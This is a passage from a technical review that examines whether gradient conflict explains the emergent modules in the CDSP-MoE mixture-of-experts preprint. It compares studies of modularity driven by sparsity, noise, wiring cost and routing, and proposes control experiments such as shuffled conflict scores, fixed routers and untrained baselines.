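Once the router stops choosing an expert, the classification loss no longer produces a gradient on the expert's links, and the expert's conflict score is zero because it has no gradients to compare. Only the L1 penalty still changes the links. The entry for the expert's own block starts at 4.0, which corresponds to a strength of 0.98, and falls by about 0.05 per step. After 4.0/0.05 = 80 steps, the entry is near zero and the strength is near 0.5. If Gan and Lei trained on all 180,000 images in the standard training sets,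 80 batches of 128 are less than 6% of the first epoch.

The entry for a regularly used expert also has a gradient from the classification loss. If this gradient is much larger than 0.0001, AdamW scales the step by the larger gradient and L1 has little effect. L1 could therefore weaken the unused experts and leave the used ones strong.

If this account is right, the oligarchy only shows which experts the router was using. Without a load-balancing loss, a router should settle on a few experts through the self-reinforcing competition that Nowlan and Hinton described in 1991. Gan and Lei also name only the four strong experts when they describe CDSP-MoE's routing. The account is inferred from the published equations and settings, but it can be checked against the link strengths. L1 pulls an entry to zero and no further, so the own-block links of the unused experts should have settled near a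 strength of 0.5. If something had actively cut those links, their strengths should be close to 0.

### Was the penalty active?

The reported losses raise a more basic doubt, because the conflict penalty may have been near zero from epoch 2 to epoch 10. The conflict and L1 penalties together came to about 0.0006 over that period, and L1 alone could account for this. Four entries of 1.5, each corresponding to a strength of 0.82, add up to 6, and multiplying by the L1 coefficient of 0.0001 gives 0.0006.

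Even weak conflict should have been visible in this total, because the conflict penalty has a weight of 10. The published loss multiplies each link's entry in the topology matrix by the conflict score of the two experts involved, and then by this weight. Take a single link with an entry of −2.2 and a conflict score of 0.004, about the average score for unrelated random gradients with 8,192 entries. Its contribution would be

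10 × (−2.2) × 0.004 = −0.088

which is almost 150 times as large as the reported total, and negative. Unless positive and negative contributions cancelled almost exactly, conflict scores must have been very close to zero from epoch 2 onwards.

The published expert size, 32 dimensions, would explain why. At that size, an expert uses only the block it is most strongly linked to, and each of the four strong experts probably still used its own. They would then have shared no weights, so their gradients could not have conflicted.

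But the reported alpha sparsity of about 0.3 suggests the opposite. It means that about 19 of the 64 strengths are below 0.1, which requires entries below −2.2. L1 cannot push an entry below zero and hold it there, so something else must have driven these entries that low. These entries alone would also add about 19 × 2.2 × 0.0001 = 0.0042 to the L1 penalty, seven times the reported total for both penalties.

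The expert size is uncertain. Gan and Lei's list of settings gives 32 dimensions, but elsewhere in the preprint they define it as the size of the pool divided by the square root of the number of experts, which is 256/√8, or about 90. Experts of that size would use parts of other experts' blocks from the start, so they could conflict immediately. That would make the alpha sparsity easier to explain, but the tiny penalty harder to explain.

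The published numbers therefore do not show that the conflict penalty had any effect during the epochs when the final grouping appeared. A plot of the conflict scores, or the code, could settle this. Gan and Lei describe their preprint as work in progress, and even if the penalty was inactive in this experiment, it might work with other settings.

### Watching groups of neurons form

Li and Li instead observed a network trained without a conflict penalty. They trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, from scratch in two runs and recorded its state at every step. Each step used about 2.1 million tokens.

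They tested the model on 14 small tasks in language, physical reasoning and reasoning about what other people think. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one place, and this difference changes the correct next word. Most of their results concern three versions of one grammatical rule, that a determiner must agree with its noun, as in "this book" and "these books". The first version uses regular nouns, the second uses irregular nouns, and the third puts an adjective between the determiner and the noun.

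To find the neurons that matter for a task, they used attribution patching. For each neuron, this method calculates

(activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × gradient of the difference in output

which estimates how much the neuron contributes to the change in the model's answer. For each task, Li and Li kept the 983 neurons with the highest scores, 1% of the total, and measured what share of these neurons two tasks had in common. Two random sets of this size would share about 1%.

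They used a baseline of 4.2%, the average overlap at step 1 between the adjective version and each of the other two. They chose this over 1% because many tasks share some neurons whatever their content. At step 0, when the weights were still random, the regular and irregular versions already shared 15.3% of their neurons, about 3.6 times the baseline, while each shared less than 3% with the adjective version.

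The overlap between the regular and irregular versions stayed between 13% and 16% for the first 17 steps of the second run. It then grew mainly in two jumps. The jump at step 19 added about 7 percentage points, and the one at step 80 added about 15, taking the overlap above 50%. The first run had similar jumps at slightly different steps.

Li and Li also looked for conflict by comparing the tasks' gradients on the shared neurons. In the first run, agreement between the gradients fell below that of a random control as the shared group expanded, then recovered after the group lost some neurons. One would expect this if conflict were sorting the neurons. In the second run, the dips in agreement were only a third to a half as deep and never went significantly below the control, and no large loss of neurons followed.

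They conclude that avoiding interference "cannot be the origin" of the division, because the division exists before learning and the clear conflict pattern appears in only one of the two runs.

### How much this counts against conflict

The overlap at step 0 is only a statistical alignment between the inputs, the random features and the output layer, as Li and Li say. It is not yet a functional module, because a network with random weights has not learned any grammar.

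Some of that alignment may come from where the prompts differ. In Pythia's first layer, the neurons studied receive only the word at their own position, because the attention heads run in parallel with them and pass information only to later layers. Attribution is measured at the last word of the prompt, which is the determiner in the regular and irregular versions and the adjective in the third. The determiner differs between the two prompts of a pair. If the adjective is the same in both, no first-layer neuron can respond differently at that position, and all the first-layer scores must be zero.

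Li and Li do find scores of exactly zero in the first layer for the adjective version, whereas 39% to 45% of the top neurons for the other two versions lie in that layer. The initial division could therefore reflect the position of one word more than the demands of the tasks. This explanation is an inference from Pythia's design, and Li and Li leave the cause open. It is hard to reconcile with one of their tests, in which the first-layer neurons remained after they inserted a random word between the determiner and the noun. The explanation holds only if the inserted word differed between the two prompts.

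Whatever its cause, the early overlap is a problem for the claim that conflict breaks the symmetry, because the inputs and the architecture had made some tasks more alike than others before the first training step. They probably did so in CDSP-MoE too, given how different its three datasets look.

The initial pattern may not explain why the overlap later grew, because only about 10% to 22% of the neurons in the three tasks' sets at step 85 had been there at step 1. Li and Li put more weight on another measure, the share of the final shared neurons that already had a positive attribution score at step 1. This was 79% in the first run and 53% to 64% in the second. But if positive and negative scores were equally common at step 1, chance would give 50%, which is not far below the second run's figures.

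Learning clearly played some part in the growth. The jumps occurred only in the language tasks, which the model was beginning to learn. It made almost no progress on the physical tasks, whose sets usually overlapped about as much with other domains' sets as with each other. So the evidence from step 0 does not rule out a role for conflict later in training.

The second run is better evidence on that point because both jumps occurred in it without a pronounced conflict cycle. Such a cycle therefore does not seem necessary for the jumps, though milder conflict could still have contributed. It is unclear why only the first run had a pronounced cycle. The two runs used different numerical precision, but Li and Li have not confirmed that this was the only difference.

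The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. The main result is that two versions of the same rule came to share neurons. Under the crosstalk argument, tasks with contradictory demands should separate, but there is little reason to expect regular and irregular nouns to place contradictory demands on how a model processes "this" or "these". A stronger test would follow tasks whose gradients are known to conflict in some layers, such as the mathematics and question answering that Ding and colleagues studied.

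Another of their measurements shows that gradients can be a poor guide to how much the weights change. The neurons shared by the regular and irregular versions received 2.25 to 2.73 times as much gradient as those of the adjective version. Yet the updates to the two groups were about equal in size, because the optimiser rescales each weight's gradient before taking a step.

The evidence also covers a very short stretch of training, with the longest analysis ending at step 165, after about 350 million tokens. The relative size of the second jump depends on the baseline. It is 20 times the typical variation between steps in the first 17 steps, but only 6 times the typical variation over the whole run. Li and Li have no explanation for two changes of almost the same size, one down and one up, between steps 114 and 116. They say a replication across seeds is planned but incomplete. They have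 also fixed their predictions in advance for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but do not yet have measurements to test them.

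## Modules that form without a conflict penalty

Even if the conflict penalty was active in CDSP-MoE, other parts of the training could have divided the network into modules. The router made the experts compete for inputs, and an L1 penalty weakened the links between experts and shared weights. Pressures like these, and several others, have produced modules in networks that had no conflict penalty. When one of them acts alongside a conflict penalty, it could also explain any modules that appear.

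### Competition for inputs

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* introduces Sparse Competitive Modules (SCM), a method that makes groups of neurons compete within an ordinary layer. It divides a layer of 512 neurons into a few modules, usually four. For each image, only the module with the strongest overall activity stays on, in training and in testing. The method selects modules by their own activity, so it has no router.

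SCM adds two entropy terms to the loss. For each image x, the method turns the strengths of the modules' activity into shares q(x) that sum to one. The entropy H of these shares is zero when one module has the whole share, and highest when all the shares are equal. The added loss is

average of H(q(x)) over the batch − H(average of q(x) over the batch)

The first term makes the choice of module for each image confident, and the second keeps all modules in use across the batch. With two modules and two images, the loss is zero if both images activate the modules equally, because both entropies are ln 2. It is also zero if both images activate only the first module, because both entropies are then zero. The loss reaches its minimum of −ln 2 only when each image activates a different module. It uses no class labels, compares no gradients, and does not specify which images should share a module.

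The main experiment used a small convolutional network and photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. In networks without a selection rule, the most active module counts as the chosen one. With four modules, the mutual information between class and module can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39.

| Network | Accuracy | Mutual information between class and module |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.8% | 0.04 |
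| Training for clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Learned router with load balancing | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| SCM | 57.8% | 0.65 |

Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. The entropy terms alone don't explain this, because sorting the photographs by brightness could satisfy them equally well. This grouping must come from the classification task or from visual similarities between classes in the same category.

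The groupings partly recurred in separately trained networks. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in a network with four modules, 28% also shared a module in another network with eight, compared with 14% by chance. If the eight modules had been equal halves of the four, the figure would have been about 48%.

The learned router is the most informative comparison for CDSP-MoE. Like the baseline that Gan and Lei trained without task IDs, it has a load-balancing loss and no conflict penalty. Yet the learned router's modules carried a lot of information about the classes, so load balancing does not always force unrelated inputs into the same module. The data may explain the difference, because a hundred classes divide evenly among four modules, while three datasets do not divide evenly among eight experts.

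Ablation gives weaker support for SCM. The researchers assigned each class to the module that won most of its images, then removed one module at a time. In the second of three fully connected layers, removing a module lowered accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on its own classes and 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0. In the ordinary network, where the "modules" were arbitrary blocks of neurons, the gap was 10.6. Such a gap can arise from the assignment alone, because each class belongs to the block that responds to it most strongly. The difference between the networks was clearer in the third layer, where the gap was 18.2 for SCM and 6.8 for the ordinary network, but all these figures come from a single seed.

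Another control kept the entropy terms but left all the modules active during training. How strongly each module responded still came to depend on the input's class. But the network performed poorly when only the most strongly active module was kept on during testing, because the modules had come to depend on each other. Modules can therefore specialise in what they respond to without being able to work alone.

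### Penalties on the number of connections

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) obtained specialised groups of weights with an L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded weights to zero. Their networks had three hidden layers of 300 neurons. Each network received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and had to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with a separate set of outputs for each result.

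They estimated how much each rule's output would change if they removed a given weight, and counted only the top quarter of the weights in each layer for each rule. If p_r is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule r, the weight's concentration is

(Σ p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

The result is 1 if the weight matters for only one rule, 0.375 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all five. A layer's specialisation score is the average concentration of its weights, with important weights counting for more.

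Across 30 runs per condition, the median score in the deepest hidden layer at the end of training was 0.28 without a weight penalty, 0.48 with a weak L1 penalty, and 0.88 with an L1 penalty five times as strong. The first layer remained much less specialised. An L2 penalty, which mainly shrinks large weights and hardly affects small ones, produced lower scores in the deeper layers than L1 did. The penalty therefore had to remove weights altogether, not just limit their size.

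To test what these groups do, Shi and colleagues removed all the weights except those important for one rule. The reduced network kept much of its accuracy on that rule and did worse on the others. They also calculated a(a + b) by passing the addition group's output to the multiplication group, without further training. With the two strongest penalties, this combination was at least as accurate as the full network.

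However, accuracy here is the share of bits that are correct, and guessing gets about half of them right. The weakest full network got only 78% of the bits of a(a + b) right, so a group of weights that guessed could have reached 64% of that network's accuracy.

Part of the division also comes from the design, because each rule has its own outputs. If the penalty leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer connected to only one rule's outputs, every weight into that neuron can affect only that rule. The score in the deepest layer would then be high even if training had produced no further division. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they specified the tasks and outputs in advance, and that it is unknown whether the same method would find unlisted tasks.

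CDSP-MoE applies its L1 penalty to the topology matrix, not to the weights, so these results may not apply to it directly. They do show that a penalty on connections can make a network more specialised without a loss term that compares gradients.

### Noise that grows with activity

Modules can also emerge when neurons are noisy, provided the noise grows with their activity. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained fully connected networks to calculate four unrelated functions, each of a different input. The simplest solution has four separate channels, but a network can also mix the inputs in its early layers and undo the mixing later.

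During training, they added random noise to the activity h of each neuron, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. At α = 0, the noise is equally strong at every level of activity. At α = 1, it resembles the variability in the firing of biological neurons, which is roughly a Poisson process. At α = 2, its standard deviation is proportional to |h|.

The test for modules compares the incoming weights of neurons in each layer and counts the groups with similar sources. The count comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities. An eigenvalue near zero indicates a group almost cut off from the rest, so four clean channels produce four eigenvalues near zero and a jump before the fifth. The jump appeared at α = 1 and α = 2 but not at α = 0.

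This can be explained by following the noise to the next layer. Noise with variance σ²|h|^α passes through an outgoing weight w and adds w²σ²|h|^α to the expected squared error. In a network with one hidden layer, the total is

extra error = σ² Σ w²|h|^α

summed over all outgoing weights. Qian and colleagues removed the noise, added a penalty of this form to the loss, and again obtained four channels. An ordinary L2 penalty did not produce them.

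A linear network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, which must copy both inputs to its outputs, shows why. When α = 1 and only one input is active at a time, each hidden neuron adds to the penalty the sum of its squared outgoing weights times the sum of its absolute incoming weights. If each neuron carries one input, the penalty is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. If both neurons carry an equal mixture, with all weights equal to 1/√2 or −1/√2, each adds 1 × √2 and the penalty is 2.83. The sum of the squared weights is 4 in both networks, so an L2 penalty is the same for both.

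Qian and colleagues tested whether the channels follow the structure of the task. When the network had to mix two of the inputs before applying the functions, its first layer had three groups instead of four, and its later layers had four. When it had to mix two of the results instead, it kept four channels until the last layer. This is better evidence than a high modularity score alone, because the modules changed in the way the task required.

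Stronger noise made the network more modular but less accurate, and replacing the ReLU-type units with ones that level off at high activity weakened the effect. The data needed also grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output ignores an input, the network needs nearby examples that differ in that input. If this requires dividing each input's range into five intervals, there are 5⁴ = 625 regions to sample with four inputs and 5⁸ = 390,625 with eight.

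Dropout also produced modules. Qian and colleagues expected this because switching off a neuron adds more noise when the neuron is more active. This noise may be a second reason dropout made the networks in Filan and colleagues' shuffling tests more clusterable, besides the redundancy that Lange and colleagues found.

L1, by contrast, gave very sparse networks without clear groups. The apparent contradiction with Shi and colleagues may arise because the two studies measure different things. Shi and colleagues measured which rules each weight affects, while the study that found no clear groups looked for neurons with similar sources, using eigenvalues that become unstable when many neurons are disconnected. L1 also favours separate channels in the example with two inputs, since the absolute weights sum to 4 in the separate network and 5.66 in the mixed one. An L1 penalty could therefore specialise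 a network but leave too few neurons in each channel to be detected as a group.

### The cost of long connections

Another pressure comes from imagining that the neurons occupy space. Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed this method in 2023 under the name brain-inspired modular training. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, adapted it to reinforcement learning. They gave each neuron a position on a plane and added a penalty to the loss for every weight:

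log((d − s)|w| + 1)

where d is the distance between the two neurons and s is a constant. Long, strong connections cost the most. At intervals, the procedure also swaps the positions of heavily connected neurons with others in the same layer if this lowers the total cost. The positions have no direct effect on the network's output, but they change which weights are cheap to keep.

The networks controlled agents in three small grid worlds. In two, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, and in the third it had to go to the correct one of two keys. As the penalty grew stronger, the networks divided into parts that each handled movement along one axis. Networks trained without the swaps, or with a penalty that didn't depend on distance, were less modular, so sparsity alone did not explain the result.

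Soligo and colleagues measured the share of a module's connections that stay inside it, and how well groups found from the weights matched those found from the neurons' activity. Both values rose as the penalty got stronger. Their search for modules merges groups to maximise the sum of the two values, so some modularity will appear in any network. The increase is more informative than the values themselves, because networks with weak penalties went through the same search.

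They then disrupted individual modules by setting all of a module's parameters to −50. This reduced movement along the module's axis by 83% in one network and 95% in another. If the module includes the outputs for that axis, as their diagrams suggest, this drop is unsurprising, because large negative parameters would push those outputs down whatever the module had computed. In the obstacle worlds, the share of the agents' actions that failed did not rise after they lost a module, which is a better sign of separation. The agents could still use the remaining modules to steer safely along the other axes.

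At the point where modules emerged, the agents' average return fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle worlds and by 0.8% in the world with keys. The tasks were easy to divide, since the network had separate coordinates and actions for each axis. In CDSP-MoE's input, only the task IDs separate the datasets this neatly.

### Rewarding clusters directly

The most direct approach is to choose the groups in advance and reward connections inside them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, define the clusterability of a layer as

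C = sum of w² inside the groups / sum of all w²

and add a term to the loss that rewards a high C. An earlier workshop paper on this approach has been withdrawn, so the 2025 paper is the one to rely on. With k equal groups, C is about 1/k for random weights. An ordinary network trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10 reached only 0.6 for two groups, where chance is 0.5. With the added term, a small transformer learned modular addition perfectly while all its components became completely clusterable.

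Separate wiring did not make the groups more specialised. In the CIFAR-10 network, some groups were sufficient and necessary for certain classes. For example, one group could recognise trucks with all the others off, and the network could not recognise them with only that group off. But groups in the ordinary network also specialised in classes. In a Gemma language model fine-tuned on chemistry problems, groups hardly specialised with or without the term. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single group usually could not solve an example alone.

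Golechha and colleagues conclude that the modular networks show no more task specialisation than ordinary ones, though they say it might exist at another level of detail. They do report smaller circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular functions, in the CIFAR-10 network. Smaller circuits are easier to trace, but they don't show what any of the groups does.

The SCM experiments tested the same kind of training as a comparison, and their results mostly agree. The clustered network carried almost no more information about the classes than the ordinary one. However, its ablation gap in the second fully connected layer was 21.9 points, twice that of SCM. The damage from ablation was therefore selective, but the classes were divided very unevenly, with 69 of the 100 in one module. Clustered training also does not always reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the clustered network got 49.0%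 right and the ordinary one 47.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

Ordinary training is therefore another possible explanation for specialised modules. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had groups that specialised in classes, the ordinary ImageNet network had ablation gaps, and the Pythia-410M study found that related grammatical tasks came to share neurons without any added pressure. A specialised module in a network trained with a conflict penalty is evidence that the penalty had an effect only if the module is more specialised than those in the same network trained without the penalty.

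### Is conflict still the underlying cause?

A supporter of the conflict account could accept all these results and reply that the pressures work by reducing interference. Tasks that share weights interfere with each other, so a small push towards separation could be enough, because training runs more smoothly once they separate. If so, conflict would still be the reason networks divide, even when training doesn't penalise it.

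SCM fits this reply well. In the divided layer, only the winning module receives a gradient from the classification loss, so two images that activate different modules can't pull that layer's weights in opposite directions. But in the control where all modules stayed active, the modules' activity still came to follow the classes, even though each image could affect every module's weights. This kind of specialisation therefore didn't require keeping the gradients apart, though doing so may explain why only SCM produced modules that work alone.

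The noise experiments suggest that "interference" covers both gradient conflict during learning and noise that leaks from one channel into another channel's output while the network runs. In the example with two inputs, the separate and the mixed network both copy their inputs perfectly. The errors on both outputs are zero, and so are their gradients, so the gradients cannot conflict. The penalty is still 2 for the separate network and 2.83 for the mixed one. Training with the penalty therefore favours the separate network even without gradient conflict, though conflict might contribute earlier, before the errors reach zero.

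Shi and colleagues' results come closest to a direct test. They multiplied the loss for one rule by five and compared each network with an equally weighted one. Emphasising a² or b² improved accuracy on that rule and lowered the average on the others, as expected if the rules compete. Emphasising ab or a(a + b) improved accuracy on every rule. They then calculated each group of weights' relative accuracy on its own rule minus its average on the others. This margin was about 0.16 to 0.19 when the rules improved together and much smaller when there was a trade-off. If competition between the rules produced specialisation, the margin should have been larger when there was a trade-off.

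A trade-off in final accuracy does not prove that the gradients conflicted during training. Giving one rule's loss more weight also weakens the L1 penalty relative to it. Increasing the weight on a + b also made the network worse at a + b, so the weighting changed more than the balance between the rules.

Golechha and colleagues compared the gradients of different parameters during training and grouped neurons whose weights tended to change together. These groups were slightly more clusterable than groups based on the weights, but still not far above chance. The advantage disappeared once they trained for clusterability, so they used arbitrary blocks instead. This is evidence against the idea that gradients reveal natural places to divide a network, but it is indirect because they compared gradients between parameters, not between tasks.

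Soligo and colleagues describe wiring, activity and behaviour, none of which shows how much the gradients conflicted. But their control networks, like those of Qian and colleagues, learned the same tasks without the full pressure and divided less or not at all, despite having the same opportunities for conflict. So whatever conflict these tasks produced was not enough by itself to create modules, though it may still have helped once another pressure was present.

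The reply is strongest for networks with gates. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Task Abstractions Emerge in Linear Networks with Fast and Bounded Units*, analyse linear networks in which quickly changing gates learn the structure of the tasks without labels. A minimal example, simpler than their networks, shows how this can happen. Let the output be

c w₁x + (1 − c) w₂x

where the gate c must stay between 0 and 1. Two tasks alternate in long blocks. Task A is to return x, and task B is to return −x. At x = 1, if e is the target minus the output, gradient descent on the squared error changes w₁ in proportion to ec, w₂ in proportion to e(1 − c), and c in proportion to e(w₁ − w₂).

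Suppose c starts at 0.5, w₁ at 0.2 and w₂ at −0.2. When task A begins, the error e is 1 and both weights rise, which moves w₂ away from the value needed for B. But c rises too, and if it learns much faster than the weights, it soon reaches 1. After that, w₂ receives no gradient and w₁ learns A alone. When B begins, the error becomes negative and c quickly falls to 0, so w₂ learns B while w₁ keeps what it has learned. By the time the weights reach 1 and −1, their difference has grown from 0.4 to 2, so the gate responds five times as fast to an error of the same size.

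Reduced interference preserves the division, which lasts only if each task leaves the other's weight unchanged. With a slow gate, both weights would follow whichever task was current. But the gate responds only to the present error and doesn't compare the gradients of A and B. If c starts at 0.5 and the two weights start equal, the gate receives no gradient and the weights receive identical ones, so they stay equal even though the two tasks require exactly opposite outputs. In this model, a difference in the initial weights starts the division.

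## Controls that would separate structure from artefact

Competition between experts, penalties on weights and noise can also produce modules, so a test of the fifth premise needs networks that differ only in the conflict signal. CDSP-MoE is small enough that researchers could train many versions of it, each with several seeds.

### Changing one thing at a time

Every version should use the same set of seeds, so that each run has counterparts with the same initial weights and image order. Apart from the changes listed in the table below, everything else should also stay the same, including the load-balancing loss, which was one of several differences between CDSP-MoE and its baselines.

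The penalty also acts only when experts share weights. At the published expert size, matched runs with and without the penalty would train identically until two experts began to share weights. If the two networks still have exactly the same weights after ten epochs on hardware with repeatable arithmetic, the penalty never acted. The larger experts given by Gan and Lei's formula would share weights from the start.

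| Version | What changes | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty off | The conflict penalty has a weight of zero | Other parts of the design divide the datasets |
| Shuffled scores | Each pair of experts receives another pair's conflict score | Pruning of this strength is enough, whichever experts conflict |
| Noise scores | The scores come from random vectors | Chance conflict is enough |
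| Random pruning | Training cuts random links until the sparsity matches | Having fewer links is enough |
| L1 alone | An L1 penalty on link strengths replaces the conflict penalty | Pressure to use few links is enough |
| Equal task IDs | All versions see IDs equally often, and in a second set of runs never | The labels taught the router the division |
| Fixed router | A random or hash rule that never learns assigns the images | Similar images go to the same expert without any learning by the router |
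| Untrained network | No training takes place | The images and the initial weights already produce the division |
| Matched ablation | Researchers remove random groups of weights with the same size, weight norm and usage as an expert | Removing any group this large and busy does the same damage |

A hash rule is a fixed formula that assigns each input to an expert. The weight norm is the overall size of a group's weights, and usage is how much of the data passes through the group.

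### Keeping the pressure and removing the information

The shuffled version is the most informative comparison, because the network starts with the same conflict scores but they no longer indicate which experts conflict. Researchers should use one fixed shuffle throughout each run. Suppose that, of the 28 pairs formed by eight experts, four always have a score of 0.14 and the rest always have zero. A fixed shuffle moves the steady pressure to four arbitrary pairs. A new shuffle at every step would instead give all 28 pairs an average score of 0.02, which removes the steady pressure along with the information.

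Real scores could fail to beat shuffled ones for another reason. Judging by the equations, the penalty appears to weaken only the conflicting experts' links to each other's blocks, but larger experts may also share weights in a third expert's block. The code may differ. Researchers should record which block each conflict comes from. If most conflicts come from third blocks, a tie between real and shuffled scores would show only that the penalty weakens the wrong links.

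The noise version matters because the optimiser could make chance conflict almost as effective as real conflict. AdamW divides the average gradient on each entry of the topology matrix by the square root of the average squared gradient. Take a link whose only substantial gradient comes from the conflict penalty, between two experts whose gradients are unrelated. Their cosine is roughly normal with mean zero and some standard deviation s. The conflict score then has an average of s/√(2π) and a root mean square of s/√2, so AdamW moves the entry at

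(s/√(2π)) / (s/√2) = 1/√π ≈ 0.56

of the full learning rate. The s cancels, so the number of shared weights makes no difference. At the published rate of 0.05, the entry would fall from 0 to −2.2, where Gan and Lei count the link as pruned, in about 78 steps. Two experts in constant conflict would need 44.

These figures are inferred from the published settings, and the code may differ. They also assume that the experts keep sharing weights and that the classification loss does not protect the link. If these assumptions hold, noise could prune many links early in the first epoch, so the amount of pruning would be weak evidence of conflict between datasets. Researchers would have to check which links disappear and whether the same ones disappear when the scores are noise.

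Random pruning and an L1 penalty test whether sparsity alone is enough to produce modules. The published L1 penalty can't be used for this test because it pulls link strengths towards 0.5. A penalty applied directly to the strengths would push them towards zero and could reach the same sparsity. The control without the conflict penalty keeps the published L1 term, so it differs from the full network only in the conflict penalty.

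### Routers that never learn

*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021) describes language models with up to 4.5 billion parameters in which a fixed hash rule assigns tokens to experts. These models were highly competitive with models that used established routing methods, and the researchers suggest that perhaps none of the methods of the time routed particularly well. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a learned router has found a meaningful division.

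*Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) compares how a learned router and a frozen one assign texts to experts. The two distributed texts in similar ways, which the researchers interpret as weak specialisation by topic.

The routing rule still matters. In the language models of *Self-Routing* (2026), random routing did substantially worse than a learned router, but a router that took its scores from randomly chosen coordinates of each token's internal representation was competitive. That router was fixed, although the rest of the network could adapt to those coordinates during training. In a test of CDSP-MoE, researchers should therefore record the routing at both the first and last training steps, even when the router is fixed.

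The choice of baseline affects how strong a learned division appears. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026) trained a small English-German model with eight experts in every second layer. They measured the mutual information between expert and word type (lexical, such as an irregular verb, grammatical or syntactic). In the layer with the highest value, it was 0.1148 for the trained router, 0.0274 for a frozen untrained router and about 0.002 for random routing. The trained router's value is therefore about 57 times that of random routing, but only about four times that of the frozen router.

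Gopinath and colleagues also shuffled the word types 1,000 times, and the average mutual information in this layer fell to 0.0003. The trained router easily passes such a test, but a frozen router with a value of 0.0274 would presumably pass it too. Shuffling labels rules out chance but not a division that comes from similarities between the inputs. For CDSP-MoE, the frozen router is therefore a better baseline than random routing.

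### Untrained networks

Comparisons with untrained networks have changed how researchers interpret the scores of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers often judge the features by having another language model describe each one, then testing whether the description predicts where the feature is active.

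Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia models and to copies with random weights. The scores were often similar, especially for the larger models. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the language model learned. The score may come from the text itself, because random layers can preserve much of their input's structure.

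Another measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Features in later layers depended less on single tokens in the trained models, but continued to respond to one token or a few in the random models. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are, in addition to the usual scores.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. The best of these restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Restricted versions also scored close to fully trained ones on tests of whether features identify known concepts (0.69 versus 0.72) and whether editing features changes the model's answers as intended (0.73 versus 0.72).

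For CDSP-MoE, researchers could make the untrained comparison by passing the three datasets through the network at step 0, without task IDs, and computing the mutual information between dataset and expert. Only the increase over this value can be a result of training. The comparison works for routing but not for ablation, because an untrained network's accuracy is already near chance.

### Random groups of the same size

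Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the ablation tests of Filan and colleagues to individual classes. They divided image classifiers into clusters and compared each cluster's units in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. For unusually many clusters, removing these units did more damage than removing the random groups, so the clustering had found groups that matter to the network's performance.

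But the damage was mostly not concentrated in particular classes. Hod and colleagues measured the difference between the classes that lost the most and the least accuracy. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, this difference was only about half as large for the clusters as for random groups. Without the random groups, uneven damage could have been mistaken for specialisation. The clusters did seem to share visual features, because in most networks a single optimised image could activate a whole cluster more strongly than expected from random groups.

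In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) found evidence against modules by using random groups of neurons as a control. Liu identified the neurons in two language models that mattered most for predicting rare tokens, then measured how strongly they clustered by activity. Their modularity was between 0.03 and 0.11, while random groups of the same size scored 0.04 in one model and 0.09 in the other. Liu also removed attention heads one at a time. In the smaller model, removing the most influential head reduced the activity of these neurons by 7.8%, compared with 7.1% for a random head.

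A control group for an expert in a mixture of experts should match it on more than size. Removing an expert that processes 30% of the images will usually do more damage than removing one that processes 3%, and removing a group with larger weights will usually do more than removing one with smaller weights. Even with a matched control, some selectivity follows from the routing, since removing an expert can harm only the images that the router sends to it. Researchers could check whether the expert's weights matter by sending clothing images to the digit expert instead of the clothing expert. If accuracy hardly falls, the two experts have learned much the same thing.

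### Planting the structure in advance

The three datasets in the published experiment differ in task, appearance and probably gradients, so no result from it can show which difference determined the routing. An artificial dataset can separate these differences. Each input would have some content x, a pattern that shows which of two domains the input comes from, and a less conspicuous marker with two possible values. The router would receive all three.

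The targets determine the conflict. Suppose an expert multiplies x by its weights v, and the correct answer for group k is wₖ · x. If the entries of x are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the average gradient of half the squared error is

v − wₖ

When v is zero, the cosine between the two groups' gradients equals the cosine between w₁ and w₂, so researchers can choose any initial amount of conflict. Giving both groups the same rule makes their gradients identical, and reversing the rule for one group (w₂ = −w₁) makes them exactly opposite.

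The gradients stay aligned throughout training only if both tasks have exactly the same rule. With similar rules, such as w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between the gradients starts at 0.6. If both groups use the same weights equally often, training moves v to the midpoint, (0.8, 0.4), where the gradients are (−0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.4) and their cosine is −1. The same happens with any two different rules, because joint training settles only where the gradients cancel.

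| Inputs | Rule | Division if conflict decides | Division if similarity decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two domains | The same everywhere | None | By domain |
| One domain | Reversed for one value of the marker | By marker | None, or weakly by marker |
| Two domains | Reversed in one domain | By domain | By domain |
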